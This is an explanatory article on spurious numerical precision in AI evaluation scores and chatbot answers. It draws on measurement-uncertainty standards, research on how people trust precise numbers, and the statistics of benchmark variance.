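# Spurious numerical precision in AI answers and evaluations

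## What spurious precision is, and the measurement terms that describe it

Spurious precision means stating a number in a way that implies more knowledge of a quantity than anyone has. Either the number has too many digits, or its error bar (the "±" range showing how far off it may be) is missing or too narrow. It is also called false precision or overprecision. It can occur wherever people report measurements. In artificial intelligence, it affects AI models' evaluation scores and the quantities and confidence figures that models give to users.

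A language model's test score can illustrate spurious precision. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models. Suppose a model answers 173 of a benchmark's 198 items correctly, and its developer reports the score as 87.37%. Which of those four digits are informative?

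All four are correct as a record of the test. Dividing 173 by 198 gives 0.873737…, so the developer could have correctly printed ten decimals instead of two. But one item is worth about half a percentage point, and the nearest other possible scores are 86.87% and 87.88%. "87.4%" is therefore enough to identify the count of 173, and the second decimal adds no information.

Most readers, though, want to know how often the model gets questions like these right. The 198 answers are only a sample of such questions, and the usual formula for a proportion gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. So the 8 is fairly reliable, the 7 is doubtful, and the decimals are noise. LibreTexts' *Significant Figures*, a chemistry text, gives a city's population as a similar example. A census may produce exactly 157,872 records, and the law may treat that as the population, but people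 are born, die and move every minute. The text therefore suggests printing 157,900 or even 158,000.

### Four meanings of "precision"

In everyday speech, people use "precise" for at least four properties. The table shows each one for the benchmark and for a traveller who weighs a suitcase on a bathroom scale before a flight.

| Property | Suitcase on a bathroom scale | Benchmark of 198 items |
|---|---|---|
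| Digits printed | Two decimals, as in 22.85 kg | Two decimals, as in 87.37% |
| Resolution: the smallest change the measurement can show | The display moves in steps of 0.05 kg | One item, about 0.5 points |
| Repeatability: how closely results agree when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions | How far five weighings in a row differ | How far the score moves when the same model takes the same test again |
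| Closeness to the truth | How far the reading is from the suitcase's real mass | How far the score is from the model's real rate of correct answers |

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) is the standard dictionary of measurement science, produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its third edition (JCGM, 2012) uses "precision" only for the agreement of repeated results, and notes that people sometimes wrongly use the word to mean accuracy, which is closeness to the true value. A scale that gives the same wrong reading all morning is precise but inaccurate.

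In the VIM, accuracy is a quality without a numerical value, so one measurement can be more accurate than another, but no measurement has an accuracy of 87%. AI researchers use the same word for the share of answers that a model gets right, which is a number. The two senses are largely unrelated, and a benchmark's figure for a model's accuracy can be a very inaccurate measurement.

The number of printed digits is the only one of the four properties that a programmer can choose freely. The formatting code sets it, and it can stay at two decimals whether the test has 198 items or 20,000.

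### What a bare number implies

When a number has no stated margin of error, readers in science and engineering infer one from its last digit. *Rules for Conversion and Rounding*, from Missouri University of Science and Technology, sets the margin at half a unit in the last place, so 3.4 kg means between 3.35 and 3.45 kg unless the writer states a tolerance. If the writer gives 3.40 ± 0.02 kg, the range is 3.38 to 3.42 kg. Other style guides allow a whole unit in the last digit. Under the half-unit convention, a model score of 87.37% means between 87.365% and 87.375%, a margin several hundred times smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points.

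The convention is only a habit of readers. The standards body ASTM warns in its *Standard Practice for Using Significant Digits in Test Data to Determine Conformance* (2013) that nobody should infer that a value is precise to the number of digits shown. This is sound advice for readers, who cannot know whether the writer followed the convention, but writers are still responsible for the digits they report because many readers will make the inference anyway.

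Rounding is also too crude to replace a stated uncertainty, because each dropped digit makes the implied margin ten times wider. Rounding the score to 87% implies a margin of half a point either way, which is too narrow. Rounding it to 90% implies either half a point or five points, because the final zero may be a real digit or a placeholder, and ASTM points out that only knowledge of the source can settle which. No choice of digits conveys a margin of 2.4 points. Rounding also implies that values outside the margin are impossible, whereas in a measurement, values far from the result are usually less plausible than near ones but still possible.

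### The GUM and what it requires of a result

The international rules for stating uncertainty go back to 1977. National laboratories then had no common method, and the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked its bureau, the BIPM, to deal with the problem. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. By early 1979, 21 had replied, and almost all of them wanted an agreed procedure, though they did not agree on which. Experts from 11 laboratories then drew up a recommendation of five short paragraphs, INC-1 (1980). JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), includes this history.

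INC-1 recommends that laboratories express every component of uncertainty as a standard deviation, whether it comes from statistics or from other knowledge. They then combine the components by the ordinary rule for variances, which is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. A detailed report should list all the components and say how the laboratory found each one. Anyone who multiplies the total by a factor to get a wider margin must state the factor. The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned it into a full guide, which was ready in 1993. BIPM's *JCGM Publications* still lists the guide's 2008 text, now with a 2026 amendment on nonlinear measurement models. The amendment does not affect a plain average, such as a test score, because an average is linear.

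The GUM treats a measurement result as an estimate that is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty. By this standard, a result reported only as "87.37%" is incomplete. Without the uncertainty, nobody can properly compare the result with another result or with a required value.

The 2008 text is mainly about well-defined physical quantities. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the new introduction to the GUM, also accepts processes that are essentially computational and properties of virtual objects. It still requires a comparison with a measurement standard somewhere in the process, which ties the result to a unit. Benchmarks struggle to meet this condition because each has only its own answer key, not a shared unit like the kilogram, so 87% on one benchmark and 87% on another don't represent equal amounts of the same quantity. This limits what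 a score can mean, but the rules for finding and combining uncertainties work without a shared unit.

The working group in charge of the GUM held a workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty in November 2025, according to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The workshop concluded, among other things, that AI and metrology need a shared terminology and that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results.

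### The basic vocabulary, with a suitcase

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. For the traveller, it is the mass of the suitcase at the check-in desk, laptop included, so weighing the suitcase half-packed measures something else. How fully the measurand must be defined depends on the accuracy required. In the GUM's example, someone measuring a metre-long steel bar must specify the temperature and pressure if they need its length to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. A vague definition also adds uncertainty. If the measurand is "the thickness of this sheet" and the sheet is uneven, even an excellent micrometer cannot give a single answer, because the thickness varies from place to place.

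Suppose five weighings give 22.70, 22.75, 22.80, 22.85 and 22.90 kg, with a mean of 22.80 kg. Their standard deviation is 0.079 kg, and dividing by the square root of five gives an uncertainty of 0.035 kg for the mean. Finding an uncertainty by statistical analysis of repeated observations is called Type A evaluation. The result here is a standard uncertainty, written u, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

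Type B evaluation uses any other means, such as a calibration certificate, a published value or experience. The traveller remembers from earlier trips that this scale and the airport's usually disagree by some 0.3 kg, in either direction, and enters 0.3 kg as a second standard uncertainty. Weighing the suitcase fifty more times at home would not have revealed it. The two components together make a very short uncertainty budget, a list of everything that can shift the result, with the size of each contribution and how the traveller found it. If they are independent, they combine to

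u = √(0.035² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.30 kg.

The expanded uncertainty, U, is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor k, and it gives an interval meant to contain most of the plausible values. With k = 2, the traveller gets U = 0.6 kg and can report 22.8 ± 0.6 kg. If the plausible values follow roughly a bell curve and the estimate of the standard uncertainty is based on enough data, the interval covers about 95% of them with k = 2 and about 99% with k = 3. JCGM insists that the factor always be stated because multiplying by k adds no knowledge, so "± 0.3" and "± 0.6" can describe the same weighing.

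Type A and Type B refer only to how someone arrived at the figure, and INC-1 warns against equating them with random and systematic error. If the traveller weighed the suitcase on both scales on twenty trips and analysed the differences, the 0.3 kg would then come from a Type A evaluation, even though the scales had not changed.

Bias is error that stays the same on every repetition, so it does not affect the spread of the results. A scale on a thick carpet may read 0.5 kg low each time, and the five readings will agree as well as they would on a tiled floor. (Strictly, the VIM calls this a systematic error and uses "bias" for an estimate of it.) A traveller who discovers the carpet's effect should add the 0.5 kg back and include the uncertainty of that correction in the uncertainty budget. If the traveller never discovers the effect, the budget will omit it. JCGM acknowledges that a small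 uncertainty does not guarantee a small error, because the person who drew up the budget may have overlooked something.

The definition of "uncertainty" is itself in dispute. The 2012 VIM defines it as a parameter, a number that describes how widely the plausible values are spread. A newer proposal defines it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to JCGM minutes, some 900 people took part in a webinar in July 2025, and about 450 gave an opinion on the proposal. Two thirds of them were in favour, but half also said they needed more justification. The draft fourth edition keeps the older definition, and the committee agreed in January 2026 to put the draft to a six-month vote. The choice matters little for someone reporting a score, since readers need a number for the spread under either definition.

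### Confidence intervals and coverage intervals

When an AI evaluation includes an error bar, it is often a 95% confidence interval. This is a range that a fixed rule calculates from the data, and the 95% describes how reliably the rule produces ranges that contain the true value. Suppose a model took a thousand tests, each with 198 questions drawn at random from the same large pool. The rule would give a thousand intervals, and about 950 or more would contain the model's true share of correct answers on the whole pool. The developer has only one of those intervals, and it either contains the true share or does not. Many people read it as a 95% probability that the true share lies inside this particular interval, but that claim needs a further assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

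The GUM does not call its own intervals "confidence intervals", because that term has a specific meaning in statistics and applies only under certain conditions. One condition is that every component of the uncertainty comes from a Type A evaluation. The traveller's interval, 22.2 to 23.4 kg, fails this condition because it rests almost entirely on a memory of earlier trips. It gives the values that are reasonable given what the traveller knows, and the VIM calls this a coverage interval.

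The same thing happens with a benchmark when an evaluator adds a judgement to the statistics, such as an allowance for wrong entries in the answer key. The resulting error bar may be better, but it is no longer a confidence interval. There is also little reason to state its percentage to many digits. For a perfect bell curve, k = 2 covers 95.45% of the values, but JCGM writes "approximately 95 percent" and notes that this level is itself rather uncertain in most cases.

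### Too many digits, or too narrow an error bar

Surplus digits are easier to see than a missing error bar, and often less harmful. A developer who reports 87.37 ± 4.72% (k = 2) gives more digits than are useful, but the error bar discloses the uncertainty and readers can round the figures themselves. Reporting just "87%" looks more modest but is more misleading, because it implies a margin of half a percentage point, only about a fifth of the standard uncertainty.

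An error bar that is too narrow is harder to catch than a missing one. Suppose the airline's limit is 23 kg and the traveller counts only the scatter of the five weighings. The result with k = 2 is 22.80 ± 0.07 kg, so the suitcase appears to be safely under the limit. The digits match the error bar and the arithmetic is right. But if the uncertainty budget includes the disagreement between the two scales, the interval extends up to 23.4 kg and the traveller may have to pay. JCGM warns that leaving out a meaningful source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions when someone checks a result against a limit. An evaluator makes the same mistake by running a model ten times on the same 198 questions and reporting the spread of the ten scores as the uncertainty of its ability. The spread reflects the randomness in the model's answers, but not how the score would have changed with 198 other questions.

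People constantly use numbers without a stated uncertainty and come to no harm. JCGM accepts this practice when an instrument is regularly calibrated or legally inspected, because a user can then infer the uncertainty from the instrument's specifications. It also accepts a single value when the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. This second exception sometimes covers a benchmark. For example, "87%" is enough if the only question is whether a model does better than guessing on a test with four options per item. The first exception hardly ever applies, because benchmarks aren't inspected and seldom come with a stated tolerance.

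Making the error bar as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem. JCGM objects to enlarging the uncertainty to cover a known bias when the result could be corrected, and it distinguishes an honest evaluation of uncertainty from a safety margin. If a traveller reports 22.8 ± 3 kg to be safe, the airport's scale will show a weight within that range, but the report leaves out most of the information the weighing provided.

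## Why people trust precise numbers

Readers who infer a margin of error from a number's last digit are using a habit from ordinary conversation, where people take a number's precision as a sign of how well the speaker knows it. If a traveller says that a suitcase weighs 22.85 kg, a friend will assume the traveller weighed it, whereas "about 23 kg" could be a guess.

### Digits as a sign of knowledge

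The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in 1975. He argued that people in conversation assume that everyone is trying to cooperate by following four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they know to be true (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation) and be easy to understand (manner). Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, applied the maxims to numerical precision. A cooperative speaker gives fine detail only if it is both known and useful, so a listener who hears a precise number can infer that the speaker knows the quantity that precisely.

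Zhang and Schwarz first asked 45 people to compare two reports of a marathon winner's time, one giving 2 h 48 min and the other 2 h 48 min 2.92 s. The second report was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind, according to 82% of them. There would be little reason to report hundredths of a second if the winner had led by minutes.

People often have good reason to trust precise numbers, because speakers tend to use precision as listeners expect. In 1995 Yaniv and Foster described a trade-off in the "graininess" of estimates, meaning how coarse or fine they are. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right, but a fine one is more informative. Zhang and Schwarz cite this work as part of the evidence that people give finer answers when they are confident. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that, among estimates people gave when unsure, those with more significant figures tended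 to be more accurate. The number of figures also carried information that people's confidence ratings did not.

Precision is a much weaker sign of knowledge when the number comes from a computer, because a program can easily add digits. A language model can write "$4,317" as easily as "roughly $4,000", whether or not it has any basis for the last three digits, and models also have their own tendencies toward round numbers. A reader who interprets this output as they would a person's words in conversation may take digits that are only formatting as evidence of knowledge.

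### Choosing the more precise adviser

In 2014 the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people use the number of digits in an answer to decide whom to trust. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their two experiments. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some with two decimal places (20.85 miles) and others in whole numbers (21 miles). The volunteers judged people who gave more digits to be more confident.

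The second experiment was a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what goods cost. Players saw price suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some not ($63), and then chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise prices. The result concerns perceived confidence. A precise price is weak evidence that someone knows what an item costs, partly because a
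person who doesn't know could give a precise figure to mislead.

Schultze (2020) measured how much people rely on advice, rather than which adviser they choose, in an experiment with 195 people and a preregistered analysis. He tested whether reliance would keep rising as the advice became more precise, or would rise and then fall once the precision became excessive. The data favoured a rise without a later fall, at least in that task, though reliance did not increase at every step.

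### When the number comes from a machine

If precise numbers persuade people because listeners assume a cooperative speaker, they should persuade less when there is no speaker. Another theory, proposed by Janiszewski and Uy in 2008, is that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. Someone adjusting downwards from $30 may move in whole dollars, while someone who starts from $29.75 moves in smaller steps and stops sooner. On this theory, it makes no difference who or what supplied the number.

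Zhang and Schwarz tested the two theories against each other in an online experiment with 112 Americans. Participants learned the retail price of a DVD drive, either $29.75 or $30, and estimated what the retailer had paid for it. Half read that the price was a major retailer's. The other half watched a computer program supposedly calculate the average price at three shops they had picked.

People's cost estimates were closer to the precise price than to the round one only when the price came from a human source. With the retailer's price, the average estimate was $8.20 below the round figure but only $4.70 below the precise one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations (d = 0.82). With the computer's price, the gaps were $7.60 for the round figure and $8.10 for the precise one, a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

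Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, seem to contradict this. They ran five studies comparing how consumers respond to precise and imprecise information from AI. Consumers rated the precise information more highly and were more willing to act on it. Three of the studies also found evidence that precise numbers improved the ratings by increasing trust. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the product it recommended.

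The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Zhang and Schwarz had only about 28 people in each of four groups. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the computer's digits runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, where positive values mean that the precise number had more influence. A modest effect in the usual direction would fit their data, so the experiment doesn't establish that a computer's precision has no effect. Kim and colleagues did find an effect for AI, but it could still be weaker than the effect for a person.

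The tasks also differed. The program in the DVD experiment only averaged prices, and the decimals in an average just come from division. A shop sets its own price, so $29.75 may suggest that it calculated the price closely from its costs. An AI that recommends a product is more like the shop, since it appears to be reporting its own assessment. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people moved away from a price, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what people thought of a recommendation.

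A much larger experiment, in which the numbers came from a machine, found a small effect in the other direction. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011), 3,422 American adults answered questions on a mock online calculator of lifetime kidney cancer risk. The site then showed each person a random figure near 2%, with zero to three decimal places (for example, 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%). Average believability on a six-point scale fell from 4.35 with no decimals to 4.19 with three. About 52% of those who saw a whole number found it highly believable, compared with 42% to 45% of those who saw decimals.

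Witteman and colleagues then showed participants a second figure with a different number of decimals and asked them to compare the two. Most saw no difference, but 20% called the figure with more decimals more scientific, while 11% chose the one with fewer. Slightly more participants found the figure with fewer decimals more believable (11%) than the one with more (9%).

In these experiments, extra digits from a machine variously had no clear effect on trust, increased it or slightly reduced it. Precision can evidently increase trust even when the source is a machine, contrary to a strict reading of Grice, but designers can't count on it to do so. The evidence that it does for AI comes mainly from shopping recommendations.

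### When precision stops persuading

Extra digits lose their influence when they are irrelevant to the question. Zhang and Schwarz told 104 people, mostly students, that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Those who guessed the figure for the player ranked eighth said 47.3% on average after the precise number and 41.0% after the round one. For the player ranked 108th, the precise number had no significant effect, meaning chance could easily have produced the difference. A fifth of a percentage point might matter between close rivals, but it is of little use for estimating the accuracy of someone a hundred places down. Earlier work by the same researchers found that precise numbers also lose their influence when the speaker seems incompetent, untrustworthy or self-interested.

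Precision can also seem unwarranted. According to the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten proposed a "congruence principle" that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of what it describes. Someone who gives an exact figure for an outcome that nobody could calculate loses credibility, but only if the audience knows that it can't be calculated. A statistician may dismiss a forecast that a war will last 412 days, but few people can tell whether a chatbot's "37.4% of small firms" comes from a survey or is made up.

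*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people's judgments of confident forecasters varied with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are usually wrong. Low scorers took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. The experiments varied stated confidence, not the number of digits, so the results apply to precision only to the extent that readers treat more digits as a sign of confidence.

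Sounding sure can also stop being an advantage after a visible mistake. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that confidence backfires when people get feedback on accuracy. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports a similar warning from Oppenheimer. Citing research in legal psychology, he said people become more sceptical of someone who was very confident and turned out to be wrong, though he added that nobody had tested this for investment advice. A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, but someone who asks a chatbot what a new roof will cost may never get a second figure to compare with the first. Spurious precision does listeners the most harm when nobody checks the figures, which is also when speakers risk least by using it.

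### Round numbers are easier to remember and use

Extra digits have a drawback even when they are warranted. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people three short news stories, each with two important numbers. One group read exact numbers, for example that the University of California had admitted 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, while the other group read the rounded numbers 30,000 and 40,000. Afterwards everyone tried to recall the numbers and use them to estimate others, such as the percentage admitted.

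The researchers counted an answer as approximately correct if it fell within 10% of the value based on the precise numbers. This put the second group at a disadvantage, because they had never seen those numbers. They did better all the same. Among the 1,047 people in the analysis, the results were:

| Task | Approximately correct after precise numbers | Approximately correct after round numbers |
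|---|---|---|
| Recalling the six numbers | 49% | 68% |
| Estimating new figures from them | 27% | 60% |

Many of the large recall errors were in the number of digits. People remembered that 40,108 began with a 4, but wrote 4,000 or 400,000. Those who had read precise numbers were also more likely to give an estimate that did not follow from the numbers they recalled, so the precision hampered their arithmetic as well as their memory.

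Nguyen and colleagues had adjusted the numbers so that rounding to a single digit never changed them by more than 10%. Rounding can cause more problems in practice. For example, a reader who needs to tell 87% from 84% cannot use scores rounded to 90% and 80%. Readers also don't want numbers rounded to a single digit. In a follow-up survey of 72 people, about 80% found two or three leading digits acceptable for numbers from the thousands to the billions.

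The kidney cancer experiment is closer to the case of a test score because it varied only the decimals. After about ten minutes on another task, people recalled 93% of the whole numbers exactly, compared with 43% of the numbers with three decimals. Some of that gap is inevitable, since four digits are harder to remember than one. But people were also slightly less likely to recall the numbers with decimals to within 50% of the original value.

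### Do error bars cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear was justified in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and in a fifth on the live BBC News website.

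In the first experiment, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom, or read an estimate about India's tigers or global warming. One group saw only the estimate. A second group also saw a range, which for unemployment was "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group instead read a vague caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the caveat. The drop for the range was not statistically significant.

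Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The text they used said that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. The range was wide, from 10% to 34%. The table compares the effects in this experiment with the combined results of the four online experiments from 2020.

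| Change compared with giving no uncertainty | Numeric range | Vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues (standard deviations) | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues (standard deviations) | −0.03, not significant | −0.21 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues (points on a 7-point scale) | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues (points on a 7-point scale) | −0.06, not significant | −0.12 |

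Giving a range makes readers trust the number slightly less but hardly reduces their trust in its source. The small drop is reasonable, since readers who had not realised that the figure was uncertain should rely on it somewhat less. A vague caveat reduces trust more and is also less informative, because it raises a doubt without giving its size. People generally dislike a risk more when they don't know how large it is.

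The result also held outside the survey setting. In a BBC News story, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range recognised that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did. Readers didn't seem to notice the word "estimated" on its own, and it had no detectable effect in the earlier experiments either. Adding "about" or "estimated" to a score therefore probably tells readers nothing about its uncertainty.

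The way a range is written may affect how much people trust a number. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues compared several ways of expressing the uncertainty in a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but adding "±99,000" or giving the range without the central estimate did. In a later experiment on migration figures, "±" did not significantly reduce trust, so the evidence against using the symbol is weak.

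Readers noticed that an unemployment figure came with a range but paid little attention to how wide the range was. When the researchers halved or doubled it, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. They would therefore probably trust an error bar that is far too narrow, such as the traveller's ± 0.07 kg, as much as a correct one.

Ratings of trust do not show what people will do. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, measured behaviour in 12 studies, mostly about sport, with 17,615 people who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. For example, a participant predicted the total points in an American football game, then saw a statistical model's forecast of 45 points, either alone or with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The participant then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the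 model's. People were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's forecast when it came with an interval, and all but one of the studies found a difference in this direction.

These results match the trust experiments on the main point, that a numeric range does little or no harm. The slight gain may arise because everyone knows that games are unpredictable, so giving only "45" seems naive. Gaertig and Simmons also suggest that people whose own guess falls outside the interval may take this as a sign that they are wrong. But the effect did not depend on whether the advice was good, and in some conditions the forecasts were random, so an interval can also make bad advice more persuasive.

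The evidence on whether ranges reduce trust is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. In their own second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to a forecast of 591 deaths a day had no significant effect on trust in either the number or its source.

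### General disclaimers, and what nobody has tested

Chatbot makers mostly use a different kind of warning, a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. An online experiment in Germany, published in 2026, tested such a notice on 508 adults. All of them read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen, but half were first told that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their ratings of its objectivity fell slightly, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

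More than half of the participants failed a memory check on the information about data sources, but excluding them changed the result little. The researchers suspect that the notice was too general. It applied equally to every sentence in the conversation, so it gave readers no reason to doubt any particular one. For the same reason, a general notice at the bottom of the screen cannot make up for a spuriously precise figure in the answer.

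None of these experiments varied only the digits of an answer in a live conversation with a current chatbot. Recent work has looked at other features of AI answers. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) varies how confidently an AI words its answers and how much it elaborates. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) compares a supportive style with a precise one when the stakes are high or low. Neither isolates the effect of writing "$4,317" instead of "about $4,300".

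It is unknown whether today's users treat a chatbot as a speaker whose precise numbers reflect knowledge, as a calculator, or as something in between. Nobody has shown whether those numbers remain persuasive after weeks of use in which people catch some of the chatbot's errors, or whether a range from a chatbot keeps readers' trust as well as a range from a statistics office does. It is also unknown whether "87% sure" persuades people more than "about 90% sure".

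The experiment would be simple but would need many people. Suppose extra digits changed the share of users who follow a chatbot's advice by 3 percentage points, the size of the effect Gaertig and Simmons found for intervals. If about half of users follow the advice without the extra digits and each user makes one choice, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

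## Stating what a benchmark score measures and what can shift it

Under the GUM, a measurement begins by defining the quantity to be measured, called the measurand, and a score of 87.37% could estimate more than one. A company choosing a model for its help desk wants to know how often the model will answer new questions correctly. An engineer checking that a software update broke nothing may care only about the same 198 questions as last time. The company and the engineer need different error bars, even for the same set of answers.

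### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected share of correct answers on a benchmark's fixed items, while generalized accuracy is its expected share on the wider population of similar items. Both are expected shares because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

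Suppose two models each answer 173 of the 198 items correctly. Model A would answer the same 173 correctly on every run, so a single run establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 2.4 points, because it might answer more or fewer correctly in another set of 198 items. Model B has an 87% chance of answering each item correctly, so it would miss a different set each time and its score would vary by about 2.4 points from run to run. Changing the items would not add to that variation, because they are all equally hard for Model B. The results of a single run would not distinguish the two models.

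Real models lie between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a mark (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

For right-or-wrong marks, the total variance per item is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, fits models' success rates on individual items well, meaning that a model gets most items right either nearly always or hardly ever. Under that curve, half the variance comes from the items and half from the run. For the score of 87.37%, the total is 0.110, so each half is 0.055. Dividing by the 198 items and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points from each source. Averaging several runs reduces only the error from the run.

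| Runs of the same 198 items | Standard uncertainty of benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard uncertainty of generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

No number of runs takes the uncertainty of generalized accuracy below 1.7 points. Only more items can do that.

NIST tested 22 models, partly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test itself). A regression method can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires extra assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a developer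 could truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the test without good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

Wang accepts benchmark accuracy as the goal when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a famous unsolved problem. For most benchmarks, Wang argues, people care about the ability behind the score. Wang therefore calls it incorrect that the makers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, based their confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone. By NIST's definitions, such intervals are suitable for benchmark accuracy, so they mislead only readers who assume they also cover similar tasks.

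Generalized accuracy has a weakness too, because someone has to decide which items count as similar. The usual formula also assumes that the benchmark's developers drew their items at random from the population of similar items, which they seldom do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. One example it gives is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers.

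A complete definition of what a benchmark score measures also fixes the test conditions, just as the definition of a steel bar's length may need to include the temperature. "Accuracy with this prompt, this software and this provider" can vary less than "accuracy", so its uncertainty is smaller, but it applies to fewer situations. The uncertainty budget should include variation from anything the definition leaves open.

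### What can shift a score

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations names two additive sources of variation, the random sampling of a model's answers and the choice of items. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the guidance's warning that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of item choice from a single run, but needs repeated runs to isolate run-to-run variation. To estimate that variation, Wang recommends calculating the variance across runs for each item, averaging over the items and dividing by the number of items. Taking the standard deviation of the total scores is less efficient. With ten runs, that standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 24%, according to a formula from JCGM. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores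 had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, can make runs agree better but doesn't necessarily make the result more certain. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang measured the noise in score differences between pairs of models. Most of the noise came from variation between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of test questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

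The wording of the prompt can also matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each gave the model different instructions, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. This is weak evidence of a prompt effect, because scores varied by similar amounts even with the same program, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Brittlebench* (2026) found larger effects. Changing the input without changing its meaning lowered scores on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21%, and such changes accounted for up to half of the total variance in performance. Those figures are maxima, so an evaluator shouldn't use them as estimates for a different model and test.

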